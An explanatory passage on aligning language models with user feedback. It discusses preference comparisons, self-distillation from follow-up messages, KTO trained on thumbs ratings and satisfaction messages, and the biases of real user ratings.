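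Ten people also compared replies from the trained and untrained models, judging 50 each. They preferred the first method's model 72.6% of the time and the second method's 74.0% of the time. Jin and colleagues left the control versions out of this study, so it confirms that the training helped but not that the users' feedback was the reason.

Jin and colleagues also report that average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. In the training conversations, simulated users pointed out which step of a solution was wrong, using human annotations from another dataset, but never gave the right answer.

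A method could learn little from useless follow-ups instead of filtering them out. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) does this through self-distillation, using the model with the follow-up in its context as a teacher for the same model without it. The paper finds that the training signal is close to zero when the follow-up is unrelated to the reply, because seeing it doesn't change what the model would have said. A harmful but relevant request could still change the model's reply and so affect training.

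### Thumbs ratings and KTO

KTO can learn directly from thumbs ratings and from user messages that express satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Shi, Wang and colleagues found 8,186 satisfied messages and 27,711 dissatisfied ones. Each message could serve as a good or bad label for the reply before it, and KTO could train on all of those replies, weighting the good ones about 3.4 times as heavily to balance the two groups.

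Shi, Wang and colleagues used DPO, as did Jin and colleagues, so their results don't show whether KTO would have done better with the same feedback. *Balancing Knowledge Delivery and Emotional Comfort in Healthcare Conversational Systems* (2025) applies KTO to conversations between doctors and patients. It labels the doctors' original replies as bad and more soothing rewrites as good, so the labels reflect the researchers' aim rather than patients' ratings. The nearest quantitative evidence is still Jiang and colleagues' negotiation experiment, but its negotiating partner was a language model, and reaching agreement is a much clearer signal than a thumbs-up.

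Ratings from real users would also be unrepresentative and noisy. Dissatisfied users give feedback more often, and Shi, Wang and colleagues warn that satisfied ones are underrepresented in their data. Changing the weights balances good and bad labels but can't recover the opinions of people who never respond. KTO's loss offers some protection from wrong labels, but Jin and colleagues gained so little from training on unfiltered data that a developer would probably need to filter ratings for KTO as well.
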